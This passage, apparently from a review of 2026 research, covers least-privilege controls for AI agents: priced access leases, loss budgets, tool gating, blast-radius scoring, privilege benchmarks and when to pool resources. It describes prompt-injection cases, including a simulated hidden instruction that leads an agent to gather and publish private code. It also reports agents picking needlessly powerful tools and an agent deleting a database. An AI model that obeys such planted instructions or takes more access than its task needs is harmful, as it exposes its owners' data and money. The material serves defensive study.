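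The multiplier s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present in the session, so it rises as the session gets closer to completing the combination. With one of the three properties in the rule of two, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses to grant the third. Combining permissions can therefore raise the price of all of them, unlike a trader's portfolio margin, which falls when the trader combines positions that offset each other.

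The surcharge h discourages repeated requests:

h = 1 + λ × the sum of 2^(−a/T) over all earlier requests,

where a is the time since each request. In the example, λ is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes, so a request made moments ago adds almost 0.25 to h, and one made half an hour ago adds half as much. Refused requests count too.

The charge is deducted from the agent's budget, which holds at most 600 units and refills by 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover the agent's total charge rate, including the new request, for ten minutes. Otherwise, the owner can approve extra credit for that task only.

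Every grant is a lease that expires after a fixed time. More powerful access has a shorter lease, up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can give up access early to stop being charged for it. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all access beyond the agent's baseline. If the agent keeps leasing the same access, the system suggests adding it to the baseline, but the owner decides.

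### A limit on access over time

The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold, whatever the agent does. Let e be the total power of its extra access at any moment. Between times t₀ and t₁,

∫ e dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ,

where b is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate and Δ is any extra credit the owner approves. The limit holds because each unit of power costs at least one unit a minute and the agent can't go into debt.

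With a full budget of 600 and no extra credit, the right-hand side comes to 900 for an hour. That would cover write access to five repositories for the whole hour if s and h were both 1. In practice they are usually higher, so the agent can hold less access.

The proposal's guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- Every route by which the agent can act goes through the issuer.
- The baseline itself respects the ceiling.
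- Someone has correctly labelled which access involves untrusted input, sensitive data or an outside channel.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can cancel them within a known time.

Parkinson and colleagues consider the first assumption the hardest to meet. An issuer could not charge for or withdraw a stray key like the one PocketOS's agent found. Cancellation also takes time, and the agent may exceed the limit by whatever authority it holds during the delay.

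### A build fix and a planted instruction

Parkinson and colleagues work through two cases in a short simulation. They chose the prices and the agent's actions to illustrate the scheme, so the results aren't evidence of how real agents would behave.

In the first case, the agent has to repair a failing build, the process that turns code into a working program. It leases read access to the public code for 1.5 units a minute and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then adds write access, which raises the rate to 14. Six minutes later it finishes and gives up both leases, having spent 93 units. Leasing read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

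Most of the saving, 96 units, comes from giving up the access promptly. An agent that leased both at the start but gave them up after 12 minutes would have spent 144 units, so the other 51 units of saving come from reading before writing.

The second case resembles the GitHub connector attack. While summarising bug reports, the agent reads a hidden instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. It requests read access to one private repository a minute, and the surcharge grows with each request. By the eighth repository, the agent is paying 49.3 units a minute. A ninth would require about 590 units in the budget, but only about 450 are left.

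The issuer refers the ninth request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it, so the owner sees one strange request for 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the attack begins, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

By then the agent had already tried to open a pull request, a proposed code change, in a public repository. Its budget would have covered the usual charge for write access, so only the ceiling stopped it from publishing the code. A second attempt, made after the agent had lost its access, also failed because the session had already handled private data.

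### Charging for actions

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a ledger that charges agents for what they do, not for the access they hold. The charge for an action is the loss likely to remain after any refund, repair or other recovery. Before each action, the ledger reserves that amount, or refuses the action if doing so would exceed the limit for the agent, its group of tasks or the whole organisation.

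Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, at a firm willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert then led them all to try to buy at once. Each order was within the agent's limit, but the firm's exposure to loss averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times.

The ledger charged each order 52% of its value, because the loss would be at most that much in 95% of cases. With this charge, none of the 300 simulated runs exceeded the firm's limit. But the firm lost business, because the ledger allowed only 14% of the orders during the rush and then blocked ordinary orders until the budget refilled.

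This budget, like other pooled budgets, is vulnerable to correlation. When the price alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed the firm as safe. Recalculating the prices helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately.

### Hiding risky tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, score the steps an agent could take to decide which tools it can see. Their software looks for the sequence of steps that reaches the goal with the lowest total score. Each step adds 1, plus a risk penalty of 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change or 4 for something like sending an email or a payment. The operator multiplies the penalties by a chosen factor, normally 2. At that setting, the software prefers a read-only route with up to seven extra steps to one that includes a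 single high-risk action.

The software also hides each risky tool until a trusted source confirms a specific condition. An agent replying to an email can't see the "send" tool until the software has confirmed the recipient.

Iyer and Babu tested seven models with 240 planted instructions each. With an earlier method that ignored risk, the models made the dangerous call in 25% of trials, a figure that reflects the test's design, since a quarter of the tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. With the new method, they never made the dangerous call and completed every task that legitimately required a risky tool. When the attacker could forge the confirmation, the rate returned to 25%. The method also does not prevent misuse of a tool once the agent can see it, so hidden text could still change what an email says.

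| | Elastic least privilege | Irreversibility Budget | Risk-aware gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a price | Each minute of extra access | The likely loss from each action | Each risky step in a plan |
| Extra access the agent doesn't use | Costs units until the agent gives it up | Free | Mostly hidden |
| Deleting a database in nine seconds | Almost free, unless the ceiling forbids it | Costs the full likely loss | Impossible until a trusted source approves |

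### Wrong prices

All three designs depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. Parkinson and colleagues reply that their limits hold for any positive prices. Molloy and colleagues made a similar argument about risk tokens, writing that ordinary access rules also rest on guesses about risk but set no numerical limit on the total.

That defence is correct but incomplete, because the limit is in units, and the charges determine how much damage an agent can do with each unit. When Mohammadi halved the correct charges, losses exceeded the firm's limit in 32% of runs. At four times the correct charges, the agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed, by value. Setting charges too high is safer than setting them too low, because someone will notice the blocked work.

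In the build-fix example, reading public code costs 1.5 units a minute and reading private code costs 3. A firm that considers its customer list more than twice as sensitive as a public web page would have to reflect that in the ceiling or its own price list, because the proposal's basic price for reading is the same whatever the agent reads.

### An attacker who drains the budget

An attacker who can't steal anything may still use up an agent's budget. Under the simulation's rules, the agent would then need 24 minutes to save enough for another build fix at the normal price. But the surcharges from the attack would still apply, so it would wait a little over an hour unless its owner approved extra credit.

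Parkinson and colleagues treat this as a loss of service rather than a breach of security, and note that a suddenly empty budget is a useful warning. The loss is still serious if many tasks share one budget. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, a misbehaving group of agents reduced its neighbours' completed work to 48% of normal. Separate limits for each group raised this to 89%. A firm with 25 tasks could cap what each task may spend on access, as it does with money.

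### Agents that ignore prices

Salim and colleagues expected hospital staff to save units because anyone who ran out would face an audit. Agents don't have that fear. In Heng's experiment, most teams exceeded a shared limit on commands even when they could see the running total, so agents may also overspend the units they are charged for access.

If the planner ignores prices, the issuer still enforces the ceiling and the budget, but the agent may pay 240 units for a job that could have cost 93. Conversely, an agent may leave a task unfinished to avoid paying for the access it needs. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents under four conditions: no price information, an instruction to use less access, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Their proposed tests include ToolPrivBench, which measures how often agents choose needlessly powerful tools. They also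 suggest using the prices as a reward in training.

Visible prices can help an attacker too. If one repository has a higher price than others, a hijacked agent may infer that the repository contains private data. Salim and colleagues similarly worried that a high price for a hospital record might make staff curious about a famous patient. Showing only broad price bands would reveal less.

### Harm done in seconds

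A charge per minute, like a time limit, is a weak defence against an action as quick as PocketOS's nine-second deletion. Even if deletion were in the class with the highest rate and the example's highest multiplier applied, nine seconds of access would use about 4 units of a 600-unit budget, before any surcharge.

Reading can be just as fast. The hijacked agent in the simulation had access to each private repository it got into for 11 to 18 minutes, but it could have copied important files into its context almost immediately and kept them after losing access. The budget's main benefit was keeping the agent out of the other 40 private repositories.

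Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to access, not harm. They recommend setting the ceiling to exclude any access whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring a person to approve each use. The firm with 25 tasks might therefore refuse to lease the right to export its customer list, whatever the price, and require a manager to approve every large payment. It could still lease write access to a test copy of its software, where it can undo mistakes.

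## Measuring damage and usefulness together

The firm can bar every agent from exporting its customer list, but it still has to find out how much damage such a restriction prevents and how much work it blocks. Measuring only damage or only success is little help in judging whether a restriction is worthwhile, because an agent with no access can't harm anything and one with every permission usually has the best chance of finishing its work.

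Both figures also have to come from the same tasks. If a vendor measures success on tasks that need only read access, and damage on tasks that involve payments, a strict limit on payments will seem to have no effect on success. Separate averages can mislead even when the tasks are the same, because an agent that finishes 80% of its tasks and avoids unnecessary access in 80% may do both in anywhere from 60% to 80%.

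An agent can easily reduce its excess access by doing less work, so Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, count "safe successes". A run counts only if the agent finishes the task, has enough evidence for its answer, leaves the system in the right state and never uses more access than the task needs.

### High-risk tools within an attacker's reach

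Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, present a system that decides which tools an agent gets before it starts a task. They measure the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting point:

blast radius = the maximum, over every tool e in m, of |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

m is the set of tools the agent has, and e is the tool through which the attack enters. Reach(e, m) is the set of tools the attacker can reach from e, including e, using only tools in m. H is the set of high-risk tools, including those the agent doesn't have. A tool is high-risk if it can leak data or cause irreversible effects.

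PRISM links two tools if the output of one includes the type of data the other needs as input. It also links them if, in trial runs, text from one tool's output often reappears in the other's input, which can reveal where passwords and keys travel.

Suppose the firm's invoice agent has four tools:

- **Read email** returns the sender's address and the supplier's name.
- **Look up supplier** takes the name and returns an account reference.
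- **Pay invoice** requires an account reference, which only the lookup provides.
- **Export customers** requires an email address to send the list to.

Payment and export are the high-risk tools. Reading email leads to the supplier lookup and to the export, and the lookup leads to payment. An attack that enters through an email can therefore reach both high-risk tools, so the blast radius is 2/2, or 100%.

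| Tools the agent has | High-risk tools within reach of an email | Blast radius | Can it pay an invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Payment and export | 100% | Yes |
| All but export | Payment | 50% | Yes |
| All but supplier lookup | Export | 50% | No |
| All but payment | Export | 50% | No |

The firm can halve the blast radius by removing any one of three tools, but only one of those choices leaves an agent that can do its job. The formula also gives the same score to an agent that can make a payment and one that can send out the whole customer list. A firm that caps each payment at $5,000 would probably much rather risk the payment. PRISM's score is a count of tools, so the firm still has to estimate how much damage misusing each tool would do.

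### Taking tools away to see which ones matter

To find out which tools a task needs, PRISM removes some, resets a simulated environment and runs the task again. If success becomes much less likely, the missing tools were necessary. There are too many combinations to try them all, so PRISM uses 512 runs for each set of tasks to train a model that predicts the outcomes of the rest. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own tools, and assigns a new task to a role based on the task's description.

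In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find out why a software release failed and file a bug report. In 31% of runs with full access, it searched the logs with a tool that could run any command. When PRISM removed that tool, the agent read copies of the logs another way and still finished the task. Removing the file-reading tool cut its success rate from 93% to 5%. A firm that set permissions from usage records alone might have kept the command tool, which the agent used but didn't need.

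Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 simulated tasks with 160 tools, drawn from three existing benchmarks. They used four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. One of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, also supplied 486 prompt injection cases. For comparison, they ran Progent's rule-based checks.

| Access | Tasks completed | Average number of tools | Blast radius | Injection cases with a high-risk action |
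|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% | 58.2% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% | 6.1% |

PRISM removed most of the exposure, while the task completion rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the restrictions may still have reduced completion. The result was weaker on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools and the most ways to substitute one for another. Agents completed 71.3% of tasks on ToolEmu, and the blast radius was 23.6%.

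The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to its exposure. When Luo and colleagues switched off the step that accounts for where an attacker would start, agents still completed 77.8% of tasks, but the blast radius rose to 27.3%. A firm can also choose to give up some task success for a smaller blast radius. Across a range of settings, task success rose from 76.4% to 79.1% as the blast radius rose from 14.2% to 21.8%.

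The blast radius in the table shows what an attacker could reach, while the injection figure also depends on the attacks used and the model. With all tools available, an attacker could reach every high-risk tool, but the agent carried out a high-risk action in only 58.2% of the injection cases. The attacks came with AgentDojo and had not been adapted to the tools PRISM leaves in place, so a firm that expects persistent attackers should put more weight on the blast radius than on the 6.1% injection figure.

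The map of links between tools is also imperfect. In 200 random checks, it included 93.8% of the tools that were actually within reach and listed 0.7 too many on average. It missed a route in seven cases, all because the agent had passed on a credential in ordinary prose.

### Permissions predicted from the task description

PRISM needs a simulator in which tasks can fail safely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a less demanding method, in which a small language model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the agent will need.

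The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an imaginary company and 15 possible permissions. An AI model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it required, and an independent expert's labels closely matched the model's. Noyan trained the predictor on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

A predictor can make two kinds of mistake. An over-grant gives the agent a permission it doesn't need, which an attacker could use. An under-grant withholds one it does need, so the task stops or someone has to approve more access. Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 by its risk, so an agent with all of them had 31 risk points.

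| Limits on access | Average risk points left | Share of risk points removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Department role | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task prediction | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

Role limits remove little because a role has to cover everything its department does. Task limits remove far more, but they also withhold permissions from many tasks that need them.

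Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to be at least 90%. None of the six settings tested met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the predictor's true under-grant rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, which is still above the 10% limit. At a rate of 23%, about six of the firm's 25 daily tasks would stop or need approval for more access. That many requests could bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw.

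Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that Noyan gave only six examples, made the opposite tradeoff. It withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained predictor at the same setting.

The share of risk points removed is a misleading score by itself, because a system that grants nothing would get 100%. Adding role limits to the predictor raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, but only by taking away permissions that two tasks needed. Of the 4.89 points the predictor left in place, 0.53 were unnecessary. A perfect predictor would therefore have removed about 86%, and any system that scored higher would be withholding permissions the tasks needed.

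This result also isn't directly comparable with PRISM's. The 15.6% of risk points that Noyan's full system leaves is a share of weighted permissions, while PRISM's 15.9% blast radius is a share of dangerous tools within reach.

Noyan added a third safeguard, a set of rules against dangerous combinations such as reading a database and sending web requests. While the predictor was working, the rules removed no further access. When Noyan assumed that an attacker had bypassed the predictor, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the remaining access in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks there. A firm that tested its backup safeguards only while everything else worked would miss both effects.

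In almost all the blocked tasks, the agent had access to both halves of a forbidden pair but needed only one. Checking what an agent uses during the task could avoid most of these refusals, though Noyan didn't test that. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker rewrote a task description to get more access.

### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

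Even with well-chosen limits, an agent often has several ways to do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, which measures how often agents choose a more powerful tool than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios has three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database and bypass its checks.

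The standard tools return a temporary error the first time the agent tries them. Of the 11 models tested, six chose a more powerful tool too early in over 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%, but errors affected even these models. In 5 scenarios, GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool. In 13 it switched to one after a single standard tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed.

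Training agents to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices, such as using an administrator's tool to update a phone number. The training cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

The benchmark also misses some excessive use of powerful tools, because it doesn't count a powerful tool as excessive once the agent has tried every standard tool, even though any of them would work on a second attempt. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts the scenarios that an agent finished without ever using a powerful tool.

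In a test of eight models on all 544 scenarios, labeling each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10 reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels with irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the standard tools had failed. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least access necessary. With both, the share of scenarios finished without a powerful tool rose on seven of the eight models, in the best case from 18.8% to 51.1%.

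Agents in this experiment did respond to visible prices for access, but even in the best result, the agent either didn't finish or finished with a tool it didn't need in almost half the scenarios. The experiment had no enforced budget, so it can't show how much more a hard limit would achieve.

### Training for restraint

Developers can also train agents to prefer less powerful tools. Yang and colleagues rewarded small models most for finishing with a standard tool and penalised them for switching to a more powerful one too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The trained models kept at least 95% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection, so a loss of ability doesn't explain most of the restraint.

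Tu and Tu trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks in which it ran commands and called outside services. For each task, they specified how much of six kinds of access was sufficient: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and making lasting changes. Software checked every action before and after it ran. An attempt to exceed the specified access counted against the model even if the system blocked it.

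On 500 new tasks, training raised the share of safe successes from 64.4% to 98.5%. About 30 of those 34 percentage points came from finishing tasks that the untrained model had failed. The other 4 came from a drop in runs where the agent succeeded but used excess access, from 4.6% to 0.8%. A joint score shows that the agent became more useful without becoming less safe, but the firm needs the separate figures to see how much the agent learned to avoid excess access.

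The restraint also transferred poorly to ToolPrivBench, where the trained model made over-privileged choices in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. After 400 more training tasks, half of them in ToolPrivBench's style, its rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with an instruction to use minimal access. Tu and Tu had also picked the best of three training runs, which achieved 97.6% safe success on a smaller test, compared with about 86% for the other two. A firm that trains an agent for restraint should therefore test it on the firm's own kinds of task and keep access controls in place.

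### Access held over time

None of these scores depends on how long an agent keeps its access. For elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues propose a measure called authority-time, which multiplies the power of any access above the agent's baseline by the number of minutes the agent holds it.

In the build-fix example, the agent held read access for 12 minutes and write access for the last 6. With a power of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, its authority-time is (12 × 1) + (6 × 3) = 30. An agent that held both for 20 minutes would score 80. The comparison is useful because both agents do the same job, but the one with the lower score gives a thief or an injected instruction less opportunity to misuse its access.

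Comparing different tasks by authority-time can be misleading. Because the score grows with time, a deletion as quick as PocketOS's adds very little to it, while an agent that kept write access during a 12-hour wait for a manager's approval would score 2,160 without doing anything.

Authority-time counts only access beyond the baseline, so a firm could reduce every agent's score to zero by making all permissions permanent. When comparing two designs, the firm should use the same baseline for both.

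### Permissions that combine across agents

Suppose the firm splits the invoice work between two agents. One reads email and looks up suppliers, then writes its conclusion in a shared note. The other reads the note and pays the invoice. By PRISM's formula, the email agent alone has a blast radius of zero, because neither of its tools is high-risk. But an attacker who controls its conclusion may be able to make the other agent send a payment. If the calculation includes the paying agent's tools, the blast radius is 50%, the same as when one agent did both jobs.

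*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations. It links one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if they can exchange messages. The link counts only if their access spans distant or sensitive enough parts of the organisation. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

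The distance between two resources depends on D, the level of the smallest unit that contains both, where the whole organisation is level 0:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, so D is 1. With an F of 1.75, the distance is about 0.22. Two resources in different divisions have only the whole organisation in common, so the distance rises to 0.875. The firm chooses the distance at which a link starts to count.

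Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss the influence one agent has on another's decisions. In the example, one agent prepares evidence about a proposed release, and a second agent reads that evidence and decides whether to approve it. The first agent can use the release if the second agent approves it. Neither has permission to do the other's job, but the first can influence the decision on its own request.

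Parisel describes a method for screening permissions, not an experiment. The method deliberately assumes the worst, so it counts any message channel as influence in both directions, even if one agent can reply only "match" or "no match". If every agent can message every other and the firm sets the threshold very low, the method assigns them all the same effective autonomy, so the measure can't show which agent to restrict first.

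The distance also doesn't measure severity. Reading a database and deleting it involve the same resource, so the distance between those permissions is zero. Parisel's method might help the firm find agents that connect separate departments, but the firm would still need another way to judge what each agent can destroy.

### Access that helps a different task

Most of these tests examine one task at a time, so they may understate how useful shared access is. PRISM resets the environment before every run, so nothing the agent learns about a supplier in one task can help in the next. If the firm cut off the agent's access to its old notes, the test would record less exposure and no lost work, even if the next invoice took twice as long.

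Some useful access can count as a mistake. If a supplier splits one purchase into three invoices to three departments, an agent has to read all three departments' accounts to notice. But it can pay each invoice without that access, so PRISM would probably remove the access and Noyan's labels would probably class it as an over-grant. Both methods identify what a single task needs, so neither can estimate the value of a strategy that spans several tasks.

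Simulated tasks are also narrow in other ways. Luo and colleagues warn that real tools return a wider range of results than their simulations, so an agent may need tools that seemed unnecessary in the tests. Every ToolPrivBench scenario has a standard tool that works, but an agent at a real firm sometimes needs a more powerful one and has to recognise when it does.

Two benchmarks make tasks share resources. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives a model several problems and one budget for reasoning, and finds that models do worse than their results on single problems would suggest. *AOS-Bench* (2026) runs tasks separately, then as a stream that shares a fixed amount of processing power and memory. Under the heaviest load, an agent system handed one task at a time took on 27% of tasks, while systems that managed their own workload took on about three-quarters. These benchmarks measure how well agents divide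 shared resources, but not whether information or access from one task helps them with another.

### Shared memory in linked tasks

Of the 2026 studies, *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how useful sharing is. It contains 800 workflows of about ten linked tasks each, in four areas: using online services, changing software, finding information and proving theorems. In one experiment, the same model and software ran these workflows with different kinds of memory. The most restricted kind gave each agent only the results that its task formally required, while the most open also gave it the full history of the other agents' work.

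To test isolation, the researchers planted one misleading record in an agent's input, such as an outdated result or a result about the wrong customer. They used only tasks the agent had completed without that record, and counted how often it still did them correctly.

| Result | Required results only | Full shared history |
|---|---|---|
| Online services: tasks completed | 74.6% | 86.9% |
| Online services: correct despite a planted record | 97.1% | 72.4% |
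| Software: whole workflows finished | 0% | 16% |
| Software: tasks completed | 77.1% | 61.7% |
| Software: correct despite a planted record | 89.4% | 71.9% |
| Finding information: correct despite a planted record | 60.9% | 80.6% |

Sharing made agents more useful and easier to mislead in the first two areas, but not consistently. On software, agents finished more whole workflows but fewer individual tasks. When they looked for information, the shared history made them harder to mislead, perhaps because they could check the planted record against it. They finished no theorem-proving workflows with any kind of memory.

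A more selective memory can sometimes keep most of the benefit. With A-MEM, which stores linked notes instead of a full history, agents completed 85.8% of the online-services tasks and resisted 87.9% of the planted records. But they resisted only 63.9% in software tasks, so a firm would have to test each kind of work separately.

The shared history also used more tokens, about 672,000 compared with 489,000. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra tokens, as with the agent teams that do no better than independent attempts at equal cost. Each of Zhao and colleagues' workflows has one final goal, so the study measures what agents gain by sharing memory within a job. It doesn't measure what a refund agent might gain from an invoice agent's notes, or what either might gain from shared money and credentials.

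### A trial with a day's real work

The firm could run its own small trial on copies of its systems. It would take 25 tasks from a real day, including any that had affected one another, and run them in their original order. The agents would share the resource in question in one set of runs and have separate access to it in another, with the same total budget in both. The firm would reset the systems only after all 25 tasks, so that agents could use what they had learned earlier in the day.

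The firm would then repeat the trial with a planted attack. The damage may depend on which task reads the hostile text and how many tasks follow, so the firm would plant it in a different task each time. That requires 25 attacked runs for each arrangement. For every run, the firm would record the number of tasks completed, the money lost and the number of customer records exposed. It should report the worst run as well as the average, because an average can obscure a rare leak of every record.

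Real work matters in this trial because invented tasks contain only the connections their authors thought of. If an agent finds a useful link between a refund and an old software fault, the firm will see the benefit only if both tasks are in the trial. One day may still be too short, since a lesson about a supplier might not be useful until the next invoice arrives a month later.

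## When to isolate and when to pool

A trial like this lets the firm compare results for shared and separate resources. It can then pool a resource if the value added by sharing exceeds the expected loss and the firm could bear the worst case. Expected loss is the average daily loss over many days, including days when nothing goes wrong. The added value includes extra tasks completed, cheaper machines and the time staff no longer spend issuing and withdrawing logins.

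A firm should limit its worst-case loss as well as weigh expected gains against expected losses. A daily 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $1,000 a day, which is less than the gain from $1,500 of extra work a day. The firm should still refuse that risk if losing $10 million would close it.

### A pool with $50,000 at stake

The firm's numbers in this section are illustrative. Suppose each of its 25 daily tasks has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure and $2,000 at stake. If the tasks have separate resources and fail independently, the expected loss is 25 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $50 a day.

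If the tasks share a pool in which any failure destroys everything, the chance that at least one task fails is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.47%, so the expected loss is about $1,235 a day. Pooling therefore has to add more than about $1,185 of value a day, or $47 per task. The firm also has to be able to afford losing the full $50,000 about once every 40 working days.

Few failures destroy everything in a pool. If a failing task takes a share s of what every other task has at stake, the added expected loss is roughly

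n(n − 1) × p × s × L,

where n is the number of tasks, p is each task's chance of failure and L is the amount at stake in each. If s is 10%, pooling has to add only about $120 a day.

The added loss grows almost with the square of the number of tasks. If any failure still destroys everything, doubling the pool to 50 tasks raises the added loss to about $4,780 a day but lowers the reserve each task needs only from $48 to about $46. Several medium-sized pools can therefore be better than one large one.

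### The same failure in every task

Tasks don't always fail independently. At the other extreme, all 25 fail together on 0.1% of days and none fails on other days, so the expected loss is $50 a day whether or not the firm pools. Between these extremes, part of each task's risk comes from a cause they all share.

| Share of each task's risk that is common to all | Expected loss with separate resources | Expected loss in the pool | Value that pooling must add |
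|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $1,235 | $1,185 |
| 50% | $50 | $646 | $596 |
| 90% | $50 | $170 | $120 |
| 100% | $50 | $50 | $0 |

The zero in the last row means that separate resources no longer help, not that the pool is safe. If tasks fail independently, a firm with separate resources would lose more than $2,000 in a day only about once in 3,400 days. If all the tasks fail together, it loses $50,000 about once in 1,000 days, whether its resources are separate or pooled.

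Agents that run the same model and read the same poisoned text fall near the bottom of the table. Mohammadi examined public records of agents that met the same planted instruction while working on different tasks. On average, the instruction led 84% of the group to take the same outside action, such as making a payment or deleting something. If 84% of the firm's agents followed such an instruction, 21 tasks would fail, and separate resources would save $8,000 of the $50,000.

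In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) used illustrative numbers to simulate how sharing a model affects a much larger group. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity. A single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses 99% of the time. The reserve per agent fell to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 used the same model.

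Using several models helps less than the number of suppliers might suggest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and reports that the programs had substantial failures in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how independent a group of models is.

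Prompt injections transfer more easily from resistant models to weak ones than the other way around. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Using a mixture of models may therefore keep an ordinary attack from spreading but do much less against one that can beat the most resistant models.

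Removing access protects the firm even if every agent fails at once. If no invoice agent can export the customer list, 25 hijacked ones can't either. Giving each agent a separate account doesn't protect the list if every account can export it. When the firm expects failures to coincide, it should put less effort into dividing access between tasks and more into removing access that no task needs.

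### Damage that the firm can undo

The calculation so far treats every loss as permanent. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the chance of recovery by multiplying the chance of noticing a harmful action in time by the chance of repairing the damage once someone has noticed.

| Kind of damage | Noticed in time | Repaired if noticed | Recovered overall | Value that pooling must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records, with good monitoring | 90% | 90% | 81% | $225 |
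| Deleted records, with poor monitoring | 50% | 90% | 45% | $652 |
| Disclosed records | 90% | 0% | 0% | $1,185 |

Faster detection helps a lot if the firm has backups, but it doesn't help with records that have been disclosed. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a cash reserve can't make up for a leak either.

Detection can still stop a series of losses partway. Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker that halted a group of purchasing agents once their losses reached the firm's limit. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss figures immediately, and 2.2 times when the figures arrived 50 time steps late. OpenAI points out that ending a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds, so the firm has to revoke the agents' access as well as stop their work.

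A high chance of recovery lowers the average loss but leaves the worst case unchanged. Even with an 81% chance of recovery, the pool would lose all $50,000 about once every 213 working days. If the firm couldn't absorb that loss, good backups wouldn't justify the pool.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of detection or repair can make a large enough irreversible loss acceptable, so the loss must be prevented. But their proof assumes that human review can't intercept the irreversible action. A manager who must approve every large payment can do so, and review may therefore work for payments if the manager reads the requests properly.

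Multiplying the separate estimates together can also mislead, because an attacker makes failure more likely, hides the evidence and seeks more access at the same time. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure was $1,775. Attacks occurred in only 3% of sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%. The firm should therefore estimate its losses separately for days with and without an attack, then weight the two by how often it expects each.

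### Tasks that read text from outsiders

The 0.1% failure rate understates how often a task fails when an attacker targets it. In the prompt-injection competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Real attackers usually can't see the agent's whole conversation, as the competitors could, but they may try many times.

Suppose 5 of the firm's 25 tasks read emails from strangers and each have a 1% chance of failure, while the other 20 each stay at 0.1%. With separate resources, the expected loss is $140 a day. If all 25 share a pool in which any failure destroys everything, pooling has to add about $3,250 a day to break even. If the firm isolates the five exposed tasks and pools only the other 20, pooling has to add about $750 a day.

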